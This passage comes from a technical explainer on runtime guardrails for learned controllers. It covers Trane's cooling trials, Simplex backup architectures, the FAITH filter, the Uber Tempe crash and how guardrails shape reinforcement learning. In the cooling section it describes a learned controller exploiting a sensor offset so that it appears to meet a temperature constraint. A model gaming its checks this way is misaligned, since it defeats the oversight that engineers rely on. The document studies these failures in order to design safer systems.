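This problem occurred at Trane's sites. Most of the early data came from the rule-based program, which had kept many settings constant, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's demand while ignoring the settings. Such a network can have a low average error on the recorded data, as these did, but it predicts nearly the same result for every candidate setting and so cannot distinguish safe settings from unsafe ones. The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing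 the change in the prediction with what engineers expected. They then reduced the networks' inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, and eventually trained only on data collected while the learned system was operating, although they had about ten times as much from the rule-based program.

### What happened in the trials

Luo and colleagues tested the system on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned system and Trane's rule-based program controlled each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

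The learned controller stayed within the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based program did. It saved less in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines were running close to their maximum and the controller had fewer choices. The trials were too short to show how much each safeguard contributed.

The limits were hard to write down. Building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in mathematical form. Some rules conflicted, and at some steps no candidate action satisfied them all. Other limits were needlessly tight, which the researchers discovered when the rule-based program took actions that the learned system would also have chosen but was not allowed to take. They worked with Trane to relax those limits.

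Some limits already varied in complicated ways. One upper temperature limit was calculated from several measurements and from values set by the building manager, any of which could change. A single fixed number would have had to suit the strictest case.

How long an action's effects last also mattered. To protect the chillers, the researchers allowed each to switch on or off at most once every two hours. Switching one off was therefore safe only if the others could meet demand for the next two hours. The networks predicted just 15 minutes ahead, so the researchers left this decision to a separate set of rules.

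Another incident shows that an observation constraint depends on the accuracy of its sensor. The sensor in one chiller read 2 degrees higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the 45-degree limit applied. The learned system learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 47 degrees, which still gave a reading of 45 in the main pipe and so satisfied the limit. If the main sensor had been faulty instead, this would have sent water at 47 degrees to the building while the constraint appeared to hold.

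The building's own control system checked every action and could change it before passing it to the equipment. Staff could also return the plant to the rule-based program at any time.

### Cooling systems since 2022

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) classes the Trane trials as two live field experiments, which by themselves weren't a wide rollout. Rawat doesn't count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning because he found no public primary source establishing that it was, though Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to Google's.

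Others have since reported results from working data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues, who used a model trained on past records to achieve savings of 14–21% in a production data centre in 2025. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells learned cooling control, announced tests on liquid-cooled AI computers, whose heat output can rise from idle to maximum within seconds. Conventional controllers wait for the coolant to warm up, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra's software reads the computers' power use and changes the cooling setpoints before the coolant warms. The company claims this cut temperature overshoots by 75–80%, and that it is extending the system across the liquid-cooled data centres of CoreWeave, a cloud provider.

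Trane bought BrainBox AI, a Montréal firm that makes learned controls for buildings, at the start of 2025. BetaKit's *Trane and BrainBox AI open Montréal lab to cut energy waste* reports that their network connects more than 68,000 buildings, but a learned model may not control all of them.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as being at an early stage. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that savings figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

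Some evidence suggests that checking a model's commands works better than training alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling study that trained a model to imitate existing behaviour and then corrected the commands the model chose. This produced far fewer temperature violations than adding penalties to the training score, and still saved substantial power.

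### Power lines

US power lines are now moving from fixed to context-dependent limits under conventional engineering rules, with no learned model involved. Electric current heats a line, and a hot line sags and can touch a tree. The maximum safe temperature of the metal is fixed, but the current that produces it depends on the weather. In a simplified model, the line's temperature is steady when the heat from the current equals the heat lost to the air:

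*I*²*R* = *q*(*T* − *T*ₐ)

Here *I* is the current, *R* is the line's resistance, *T* is its temperature, *T*ₐ is the air temperature and *q* measures how easily the line loses heat. The permitted current is therefore proportional to the square root of the difference between the line's maximum temperature and the air temperature.

Suppose a power line may reach 75 degrees Celsius and can carry 1,000 amperes when the air is at 40 degrees. At 10 degrees, it can safely carry about 1,360 amperes, so a fixed limit of 1,000 would leave more than a quarter of its capacity unused. At 45 degrees, the safe current is only about 930 amperes, and the fixed limit would be too high. A fixed limit is safe only if the designer set it for the worst conditions that occur.

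Grid companies traditionally used one rating for the year or one for each season. In December 2021 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued Order 881, which requires ratings that follow the forecast air temperature for transmission service up to ten days ahead. Companies must update these ratings every hour and account for the lack of sunlight at night. The deadline was July 2025, but several regional grid operators sought more time, partly because they had to change the software that exchanges and uses the ratings.

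The order keeps seasonal ratings for longer-term service and for times when a temperature-adjusted rating is unavailable. It doesn't require companies to adjust for wind. Wind can cool a line more than a change in air temperature does, but it varies along the route and is harder to forecast.

### What a moving limit depends on

A moving limit can fail if a sensor or the brakes are faulty. The robot's speed limit is 2.46 metres a second when a person is 2 metres away. If the distance sensor freezes at that reading, the limit stays the same until the robot hits the person. If the brakes are worn and slow the robot at 1 metre per second squared instead of 2, it needs 3.5 metres to stop from that speed.

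Late updates have a similar effect. Suppose the distance reading is 0.3 seconds old and the calculation ignores the delay. A robot moving at 2.46 metres a second and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second have come 1.2 metres closer since the reading, leaving only 0.8 metres between them. Designers can include the delay in the reaction time, but they also need a rule for readings that arrive later than expected.

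A limit that changes with the situation is also harder to test. In Section 1, adding the water flow to the pump's checker raised the number of combinations to test from about 16.8 million to 69 billion. If neural networks compute the limit, as in the cooling plants, nobody can test every combination.

These weaknesses are worth accepting when a fixed limit would make the system useless, as it would for the robot. If a fixed limit would reduce performance only a little, it is usually the better choice. For example, a waterworks with a steady flow gains almost nothing from recalculating its maximum pump rate every minute.

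### Combining a fixed outer limit with a moving inner one

Designers can use both kinds of limit together. A context-dependent limit handles ordinary operation, a fixed limit sets the outer bound, and the guardrail applies whichever is stricter.

At the waterworks in the first table, the moving limit caps the pump's rate in litres an hour at 4% of the metered flow in cubic metres an hour. If the true flow is 500 cubic metres an hour but the meter reads 5,000, the pump could run at 200 litres an hour and add 40 milligrams of chlorine to each litre of water. A fixed outer limit of 40 litres an hour, the highest rate the waterworks ever needs, would reduce that to 8 milligrams, which is still twice the permitted dose.

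A tighter outer limit gives more protection but reduces performance more. If the robot may never exceed 1 metre a second, a collision after a sensor failure has about a sixth of the energy it would have at 2.46 metres a second. But the robot's top speed is then less than half what the moving limit would allow at 2 metres.

The two limits need different rules about who may change them. Only the engineers responsible for the plant's safety should change the outer limit, and only after a review. They should store it in the local controller, where neither the learned model nor the software that computes the inner limit can alter it. Google's operators kept this kind of control over the boundaries in the 2018 system.

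The inner limit changes automatically, but engineers must approve the formula and its constants, such as the robot's assumed braking rate. Operators should be able to tighten the limit immediately, for example when a sensor seems unreliable, but should need approval to loosen it. Developers of software agents can likewise write a narrower policy for each task within permanent restrictions (Section 8).

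If a learned model computes the inner limit, retraining the model also changes the limit. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, so the system could accept an action it had rejected the day before in the same conditions, even though nobody had decided to relax a constraint. Engineers can detect this by running a fixed set of borderline cases through each new version and reviewing any that change from rejected to accepted.

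A model that saves energy or time will often reach its limits, which gives its owners a reason to loosen them. At Trane's sites, the researchers had evidence from outside the model, because the rule-based program was already taking the actions in question. An engineer without such evidence should find out why a limit was set before loosening it, which also helps identify outdated values (Section 10).

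## What should the system do when a limit is reached?

When a guardrail refuses a command, the equipment keeps running and still needs an instruction. Clipping and projection (Section 2) suit commands that are slightly wrong. If a command is far outside its limits, or the model has stopped responding, designers choose among five broader responses:

| Response | Where it is safe | Where it is dangerous |
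|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | A boiler in a large building misses one command | A car leaving a bend keeps its steering angle |
| Move to a neutral state | A heater's power drops to zero | A robot's motors drop to zero torque while its arm holds a heavy load |
| Switch to a backup controller | An F-16 diving at the ground rolls level and pulls up | A chlorine pump's backup controller needs the flow meter that has just failed |
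| Hand over to a person | An operator has an hour before a cold store gets too warm | A driver has one second before a collision |
| Shut down | A conveyor belt stops | An aircraft's engines stop in flight |

Holding a command is safe only while conditions stay roughly the same. If a car travelling at 20 metres a second leaves a bend with a radius of 300 metres and keeps the same steering angle as the road straightens, it drifts about 0.7 metres sideways after one second and about 2.7 metres after two.

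A neutral state keeps the equipment running at a harmless output, which is not always zero. For example, an insulin pump should return to the patient's usual background rate instead of stopping.

Shutting down a machine requires a state in which it can safely remain. Hobbs and colleagues note that an aircraft that lands vertically can come to rest, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit.

A handover to a person works only if the system stays safe until that person has understood the problem and acted. If that takes 30 seconds, a backup controller has to keep the system safe for that long. Designers therefore often combine responses. A robot might hold its last command for a tenth of a second, brake under a backup controller, and then wait for a person to restart it.

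### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a common way to organise the switch to a backup controller. A decision rule chooses between an advanced controller, which may be a learned model, and a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. Engineers introduced the architecture to upgrade control software safely on equipment in use.

The decision rule uses the recoverable set, the states from which the backup controller can still prevent harm. This set can be smaller than the safe set from Section 1, which assumes that any available action can be used. For example, if a tank has an emergency drain that the backup controller doesn't use, some very high water levels are in the safe set but not in the recoverable set.

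In the version that Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) describe in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, the software repeats these steps:

1. It reads the state of the system and gets a command from each controller.
2. It predicts every state that the advanced controller's command could lead to by the next step.
3. If all of those states are in the recoverable set, it sends the advanced controller's command.
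4. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command.

If the system starts in the recoverable set, it never leaves it, because the advanced controller's command can lead only to states in the set and the backup controller keeps the system there.

Suppose a 1,000-litre tank is filling at 5 litres a second. The software needs 2 seconds to detect a high level, and the backup controller then needs 6 seconds to close the valve. If water flows at the full rate until the valve has closed, another 5 × (2 + 6) = 40 litres enter the tank. To prevent an overflow, the limit that triggers the switch to the backup controller must be 960 litres or lower.

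If the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, only 25 litres enter, and switching at 975 litres would be early enough. The lower figure leaves a margin for a valve that lets through almost the full flow until it shuts. If the inflow can reach 6 litres a second and the level sensor can read 10 litres too low, the software must switch earlier still, by 942 litres. A faster valve would allow a higher switching point, but closing it too quickly could burst the pipe (Section 3).

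Some systems need several backup controllers. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes such designs. The controllers' responses can conflict, for example when an aircraft dives towards the ground to avoid another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system called Auto ICAS that considers both dangers before it chooses a manoeuvre.

### Using a backup controller that nobody has verified

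Verifying a backup controller can be very difficult, particularly when many vehicles must avoid one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by checking the backup controller's plans while the system runs. The checker always stores one safe plan, a sequence of commands that ends in a condition the system can maintain indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside. Each step works as follows:

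1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that starts with that command.
3. The checker predicts where the plan would lead. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it in place of the old one.
4. The checker sends the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest.

If a new plan is unsafe or arrives too late, the system continues with the old one. For example, if a car's stored plan is to brake for 3 seconds and then stay still, the car can carry it out even if both controllers stop working.

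Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the checker never accepts an unsafe one. This is because at every step the system either continues a safe plan or replaces it with another safe one.

This safety proof would also hold for a checker that rejected every new plan, but then the advanced controller would never act. A second proof therefore shows when the advanced controller keeps full control. Each of its commands must leave at least one safe plan available, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker must accept every safe plan. The safety proof requires verifying the checker and the mathematical model it uses for predictions, but not either controller.

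In one simulated test of the method, twelve robots with conventional controllers crossed a circle to the opposite side. The checker rejected new plans ten times, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required 1.7.

In another test, simulated F-16s flew towards one another across a circle. The backup controller used neural networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Developers had designed the original advice system mainly for two aircraft, so the researchers ran it separately for each pair. The checker required a separation of 1,500 feet.

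| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on long detours. The checker allowed paths much closer to straight lines.

These small margins depend on accurate predictions, and simulating a plan once is enough only if the aircraft respond exactly as the model predicts. For a group of seven robots, the researchers also calculated all the positions that measurement errors or disturbances could produce, and this calculation took about 2 milliseconds.

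Predicting the paths of the aircraft took much longer. The researchers' laptop simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating one minute of flight for fifteen aircraft would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers issued new commands every 2 seconds. If a result came late, the aircraft would stay safe by following the stored plan, but the advanced controller would be unable to act.

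### Enlarging the recoverable set

The proof that verifies a backup controller often covers only some of the states the controller can handle, so the software switches to the backup more often than necessary. While the system runs, Maderbacher and colleagues' method enlarges the set of states known to be recoverable, which reduces these switches.

When the advanced controller's command would take the system outside the set, the software calculates what the backup controller would do from there. If the result is safe, the software adds the new states to the set. Otherwise, it searches for a patch (a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set) and adds it to the backup controller.

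In the paper's introductory example, a value must stay between −3 and 8. The first proof covers only the range from −1 to 2. A further check of the original backup controller extends the range to 4, and two patches extend it to 8.

The paper proves that these changes never add an unsafe state or a state from which the backup controller would leave the set. The proof requires a model that covers everything the real equipment can do.

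The researchers tested the method on simulated cars with a conventional advanced controller on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. The software had to extend the set many times on the first lap, but only about 40 times per lap later. Checking a command took about 10 milliseconds, and extending the set took less than a second.

Adding a larger region each time reduced the number of extensions over seven and a half laps from 2,945 to 803. But larger regions are harder to prove safe, so the software used the backup controller 268 times instead of 123. Searching for patches was much slower. Simulating ten laps with patches took 4 hours on one track and 18 on the other, so the researchers recommend finding patches before deployment.

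The simulated car could change speed instantly, so it had no braking distance. This made its backup controller, which steered towards the middle of the track and stopped, much easier to prove safe. For a real car, the recoverable set would have to exclude states in which the car is too close to the edge to brake in time.

### Returning control without rapid switching

If the software returns control to the model too early, the model and the backup controller can alternate rapidly. Suppose the backup controller closes the tank's valve at 960 litres and the model regains control as soon as the level falls below that. If the model then reopens the valve, the backup controller soon has to close it again. Maderbacher and colleagues saw this in a simulation of two connected water tanks, when a simple controller kept requesting a high inflow while the tanks were nearly full. Hobbs and colleagues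 warn that rapid switching can wear out actuators and give passengers a rough ride.

Engineers can prevent rapid switching with hysteresis, which means setting a different threshold for returning control. If the model regains control only when the tank falls to 900 litres, at least 60 litres must drain first, which takes at least 30 seconds at 2 litres a second. Engineers can also set a minimum time for the backup controller to remain in charge.

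A latched system keeps the backup controller in charge until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, the conventional system that saved the F-16 in Section 1, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a person to reset them. The black-box version of Simplex has no latch and returns control as soon as a new plan passes the check.

Hysteresis slows repeated switching between the model and the backup controller, but it cannot correct a model that issues the same bad command every time it regains control. A guardrail can count how often the backup controller takes over and, after three times in an hour, for example, leave it in charge until an engineer has investigated. When the model resumes control, the slew-rate limit should apply to the change from the backup controller's last command to the model's first, so that the handover does not cause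 a sudden jump.

### When no command is allowed

Sometimes no available command satisfies every limit. A strong push may leave a robot unable to avoid hitting something. Two limits may also conflict. Keeping a tank from overflowing, for instance, may require closing a valve so quickly that the pressure could burst the pipe.

Designers can rank the limits in advance. If the tank overflows into a drain, spilling water is better than bursting the pipe, so the valve should stay within the pressure limit. Ranking works less well when designers also have to decide how far the system may exceed a limit.

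Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained a safety filter that handles both situations with one formula. The filter looks for the command *a* that makes this total as small as possible:

|*a* − *a*₀|² + *λ* max(0, *Q*(*a*) + *δ*)

Here *a*₀ is the model's original command, and *Q*(*a*) is the worst harm predicted at any later moment if the robot carries out *a* and then acts as safely as it can. A *Q*(*a*) of zero or less means the robot stays safe. The constant *δ* adds a safety margin, and *λ* determines how much weight the filter gives to safety.

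If some commands are safe, a large *λ* makes the filter select a safe command close to the original. If none is safe, the second term is positive for every command, so a large *λ* makes the filter select a command with close to the least predicted harm. In that case, the predicted harm exceeds the lowest possible value by at most *D*²/*λ*, where *D* is the greatest distance between any two commands. If the command is a single number between −1 and 1, *D* is 2, so with *λ* set to 100 the excess is at most 0.04.

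This bound assumes that the filter finds the exact minimum. In practice, one neural network estimates the harm and another chooses the command, so engineers cannot test the filter completely, as they could with the small checker in Section 1. Zhang and colleagues state that the filter has no formal safety guarantee.

They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of a protected area, representing the space around a person. In one task the robot only walked, and in the other it also received a push at the start. The researchers compared their filter with a simpler one based on a control barrier function (Section 5), using several settings. These are the shares of trials in which the robot stayed out of the area:

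| Filter | Walking | Walking after a push |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 21.53% |
| Simpler filter, best setting for each task | 99.95% | 84.52% |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 85.45% |

FAITH's advantage over the simpler filter was small. In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered robot's performance score, compared with 90% for the simpler filter at the same safety rate. But another setting of the simpler filter also kept 97%, with a safety rate of 99.71%. After a push, FAITH scored lower than the other methods because the robot sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area.

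In the trials where every method failed, the robot's deepest intrusion into the area was on average 40% smaller with FAITH than without a filter, and 7% smaller than with the best setting of the simpler filter. Results varied widely between trials, so the 7% difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

The choice of *λ* also matters. In a simple test with one moving object, reducing the weight to half its usual maximum kept the object safe in 99.99% of trials where safety was possible, but reducing it to a quarter did so in only 0.01%.

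Which command is least harmful also depends on how designers measure harm. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the robot entered the protected area, not the force of impact. By that measure, a slow touch can count as worse than a hard blow if the touch goes further into the area.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had modified and fitted with its own driving software. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The software had to identify objects from sensor data, but its emergency braking followed fixed rules set by engineers.

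The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives this timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software classified her as an unknown object |
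| 4.2 | 44.8 | The software classified her as a vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | It predicted that the bicycle would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
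| 1.2 | 43.2 | It predicted a collision with a bicycle, could no longer steer around it, and suppressed emergency braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The suppression ended, an alarm sounded, and the software began to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The car was slowing slightly before the emergency because it was approaching a planned turn. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road.

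Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres.

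After the delay, the software braked up to those limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. An emergency already required more braking than the limits allowed, so a second's delay would usually make the collision harder to avoid, unless the person or vehicle ahead moved away.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within its braking and jerk limits, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that point the software still predicted that the bicycle would stay in the next lane. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away and had been outside the recoverable set for a second.

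Braking could still have reduced the harm. If the car had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the woman at about 17 miles an hour instead of 39. With the jerk limit in place, the braking would have built up so slowly that the car would have hit her at about 35 miles an hour.

Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. At that rate, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop. Brakes take a moment to reach full strength, so the car might still have hit at low speed. The NTSB concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

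The software depended on the operator to respond to emergencies, but it gave no warning when it suppressed the brakes. The alarm sounded a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed other factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. Uber had stopped using a second operator in each car and had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

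False alarms are a serious problem for any system that can brake or steer suddenly. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary manoeuvre by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its developers therefore made it wait until shortly before recovery would become impossible. They set this margin at 1.5 seconds, based on a 1995 study of when pilots thought a recovery should begin. Uber's software instead delayed its response after detecting an emergency. It could have warned the operator and braked moderately while it checked the hazard, which would have been much less disruptive than a false emergency stop.

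After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the delay and then removed it. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and it brakes as hard as its limit allows, even when that can only make a collision less severe. Uber also restored the Volvo's safety systems and, when it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, put two operators in each car. When Uber simulated the same crash with a later version of the software, the car started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

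Uber reported that removing the delay did not increase hard braking caused by false alarms. The company had also improved how the software detected and tracked objects, so this doesn't show that the original version could have done without the delay.

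## How do limits affect what a model learns?

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. A training program then adjusts the model so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. A guardrail between the model and the equipment may execute a different command from the one the model proposed. The reward then results from the executed command, but the training program can credit the proposed one.

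### What clipping hides

Suppose a command may lie between 0 and 1, and executing the command *a* earns

reward = 1 − (*a* − 0.5)²

The best proposal is 0.5, which earns a reward of 1. The guardrail clips proposals of 3 and 5 to 1, so both earn 0.75. The training program adjusts the model by, in effect, comparing the rewards of slightly different proposals. Proposals of 2.9 and 3.1 also earn 0.75, so when the model proposes 3, the comparison doesn't show that it should propose less. Without the guardrail, 3 would earn −5.25 and 5 would earn −19.25. The model would quickly learn to propose less, but the equipment would first have to carry out the commands of 3 and 5.

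Projection hides less information when a command has several numbers. If two pumps share a limit on their total rate, the program can still learn which pump should do more of the work, because proposals that divide the work differently lead to different commands. But it cannot learn that the requested total is too high. Where two limits meet at a corner, projection can hide both kinds of information.

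Developers can restore the missing information with an intervention penalty, which lowers the reward whenever the guardrail changes a proposal. A common penalty is a constant *w* multiplied by the square of the change. With *w* set to 0.1, the proposal of 3 earns 0.75 − 0.4, or 0.35, and the proposal of 5 earns 0.75 − 1.6, or −0.85, so lower proposals now earn more. A constant penalty of 0.2 would give both proposals 0.55, so the model could learn to tell permitted proposals from forbidden ones, but not which forbidden one is closer to the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* cites a 2023 study in which proportional penalties often did better than constant ones or none. It adds that Bejarano and colleagues (2025) confirmed this with real quadrotors (drones with four rotors).

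### Adding the guardrail before or after training

The simplest approach is to train the model without a guardrail and add one afterwards. Cirrincione and Fagiolini use a version of this for their robot arm. During training, a penalty discourages commands that break the safety condition, and the penalty's weight increases while the average violation is above an allowed level. After training, the filter projects every command onto the set that meets this condition.

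A model trained without the guardrail may work badly with it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter usually picks the safe command closest to the model's proposal at that moment, which may not be the best one in the long run. For example, a delivery robot might learn a short route through a narrow doorway. If the filter then requires more clearance than the doorway allows, the robot will keep approaching it and stopping. A robot trained with the filter could have learned to go round.

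Training with the guardrail in place also protects the equipment. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, models without a guardrail still broke the safety limits after their performance levelled off, while the guarded models never did. The guarded models performed better early in training and learned at least as fast, perhaps partly because they had fewer commands to try.

In principle, a guardrail need not reduce the best performance a model can safely achieve. Zhang and colleagues apply an earlier theorem about a perfect filter, which always keeps the system in the safe set and changes only commands that would take it out. A model trained with such a filter in place can earn as much reward as any safe controller. Real filters also block some safe commands, which can lower the achievable reward.

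The type of filter also affects how fast a model learns. Cinun and Hu trained their four-legged robot in simulation with a filter that checks whether the robot could still stop safely. The robot reached a 90% success rate with 30.6% fewer steps of experience than with the same learning algorithm and no filter, and 34.1% to 35.1% fewer than with filters that checked only the current state. Training with those simpler filters therefore took about 5% to 7% more steps than training with no filter.

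### Recording the proposed or the executed command

After each step, the training program stores a command and its reward. If the model in the earlier example proposes 3 and the guardrail executes 1, the program can record the step in four ways:

| What the program records | Command | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal | 3 | 0.75 |
| The proposal with a penalty | 3 | 0.35 |
| The executed command | 1 | 0.75 |
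| Both | 3 and 1 | 0.35 and 0.75 |

Suppose a model proposes a command of 3 and a guardrail changes it to 1. Recording only the 3 makes it look like a fairly good command, which is true only while the guardrail is in place. Recording only the 1 correctly describes what the equipment did, but omits that the model proposed something forbidden. It also causes problems for on-policy algorithms, which assume that their data come from the model's current choices, because a model that proposes 3 might almost never propose 1. Off-policy algorithms can learn from commands that came from elsewhere.

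Krasowski and colleagues compared the four methods on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover at a fixed point. They averaged the results over five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each. Recording the proposal with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both projection and replacement. Models trained this way also received a higher reward than the average model trained without a guardrail.

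Recording the executed command improved the results for projection but worsened them for replacement, especially with the on-policy algorithm PPO. The researchers suggest this is because replacement changes commands more, so the executed command is less likely to be one the model would have chosen. They recommend using the penalty where possible and recording only executed commands with off-policy algorithms.

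Tests on a simulated quadrotor are weak evidence about harder tasks. The quadrotor could move only up, down and sideways in a single plane, and hovering in one place was both safe and well rewarded. A penalty for interventions reduces performance little in such a task, but it could reduce performance much more in a task where the best route passes close to an obstacle.

### Projection inside or outside the model

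A training program can treat projection as part of the equipment, in which case it has to infer the projection's effects from experience, by learning to estimate the total future reward for each proposal. Alternatively, it can treat projection as part of the model and calculate directly how a small change in the proposal would change the executed command.

Clipping causes a problem for learning whether it happens inside or outside the model. If it happens inside, slightly changing a proposal of 3, which is outside the permitted range, has no effect on the command, so the gradient is zero and the training program makes no adjustment. If it happens outside, an accurate estimate of future reward would also be flat around 3. However, learned estimates are rarely exact, and an accidental slope can move the proposal back towards the permitted range.

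*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves that both arrangements have the same best possible performance. It also proves that some algorithms learn exactly the same way with either one. These algorithms pick commands at random from a distribution and estimate the value of states rather than of individual commands.

The arrangements can differ for algorithms that learn a single command for each state. The researchers tested one of these, called TD3, on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each version:

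| Task | Better arrangement without a penalty | Better remedy with projection inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | Inside, by a little | Predicted future penalties |
| Steadying a quadrotor | Outside | Predicted future penalties |
| Managing a building's energy | Outside | Predicted future penalties |
| Steering around obstacles | Outside | Distance to the permitted range |

With projection inside the model, some runs on the last three tasks never settled on a good solution. Both remedies in the table reduced this problem. The distance remedy pulls each forbidden proposal towards the nearest permitted command, but no further than the limit. The other trains a second neural network to predict the total future intervention penalties, and it can move proposals further inside the permitted range if that prevents later interventions.

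With the better of these remedies, projection inside the model matched or beat projection outside it with an intervention penalty. However, this compares the better of two remedies for the inside version with a single remedy for the outside version. The inside version also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Projection outside the model with an intervention penalty is therefore a sensible starting point for most projects.

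In Cinun and Hu's test, the success rate in one unfamiliar simulated environment fell from 61.4% to 6.2% when the training program did not account for how the filter changed each proposal. The test compared a correct calculation with an incorrect one and did not include a filter outside the model, so it does not show whether putting the filter inside the model is better.

The one-number example suggests why ignoring the filter can be so harmful. Suppose the reward would keep rising if the equipment could execute more than 1. A program that ignored the clipping would raise the proposal from 3 to 4 and then 5, with no effect on the equipment. The correct calculation would leave the proposal at 3. Cinun and Hu's filter also loses less information than clipping a single number, because it applies one combined limit to a command with three numbers, and the program can still learn from changes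 along that limit.

### Does the model come to depend on the guardrail?

A model that trains behind a guardrail without a penalty can come to depend on it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* gives an example from a single state of the quadrotor task, with projection applied outside the model. After 50 updates, the model still proposed commands outside the safe range, and projecting them did not give the best safe command.

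Such a model can behave worse when somebody loosens its limit. In the one-number example, the model proposes 3 and the guardrail executes 1, which earns 0.75. If an engineer raises the limit to 2, the guardrail executes 2, which is further from the best command, 0.5, and earns −1.25. Engineers therefore need to retest a model after any change to its limits, even one that loosens them.

Intervention penalties reduce this dependence, but their weight must be chosen carefully. In the 2025 comparison, all four weights tested for predicted future penalties reduced interventions in the pendulum and energy tasks, but only the higher weights did so in the quadrotor task. Training on the obstacle task went best with a low weight. With projection outside the model, large penalties made the pendulum controller perform much worse.

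A safety penalty can also compete with the task. Zhang and colleagues argue that a small penalty may permit violations and a large one may make the model too cautious, so they trained their humanoid robot with the filter on and rewarded it only for the task. Nothing in that reward discouraged the robot from relying on the filter, so its good results in Section 6 are no evidence that it would be safe with the filter off.

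A model may depend on its guardrail even if the guardrail rarely intervenes. A guardrail that blocks every dangerous state also prevents the model from learning how to recover from one. A car that never left its lane in training has not practised returning to it. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that models without a guardrail may sometimes learn more about how a system behaves, because they try unsafe actions. Developers can measure this dependence by switching the guardrail off in simulation. On real equipment it should stay on, as Cinun and Hu's filter does after training.

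### Operating at the limit

Even perfect training can lead a controller to operate at its limit. If the reward keeps rising up to and past the limit, the best permitted command is the limit itself. For example, the cooling system in Section 5 saved energy by letting the supply water warm to the 45-degree limit.

Projection can strengthen this tendency during training, because it moves every forbidden proposal to the edge of the permitted range. The model therefore tries commands at the edge far more often than commands inside the range. Krasowski and colleagues found that commands at the edge often left few safe commands for the next step, and almost none after several forbidden proposals in a row. Replacing forbidden proposals with random safe commands avoids this concentration.

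Only some tasks reward operating at the limit. The shortest path around an obstacle runs along the edge of the safe set, but a hovering quadrotor does best well inside its safe set. Engineers can predict whether a model will operate at the limit by asking whether a looser limit would increase the reward.

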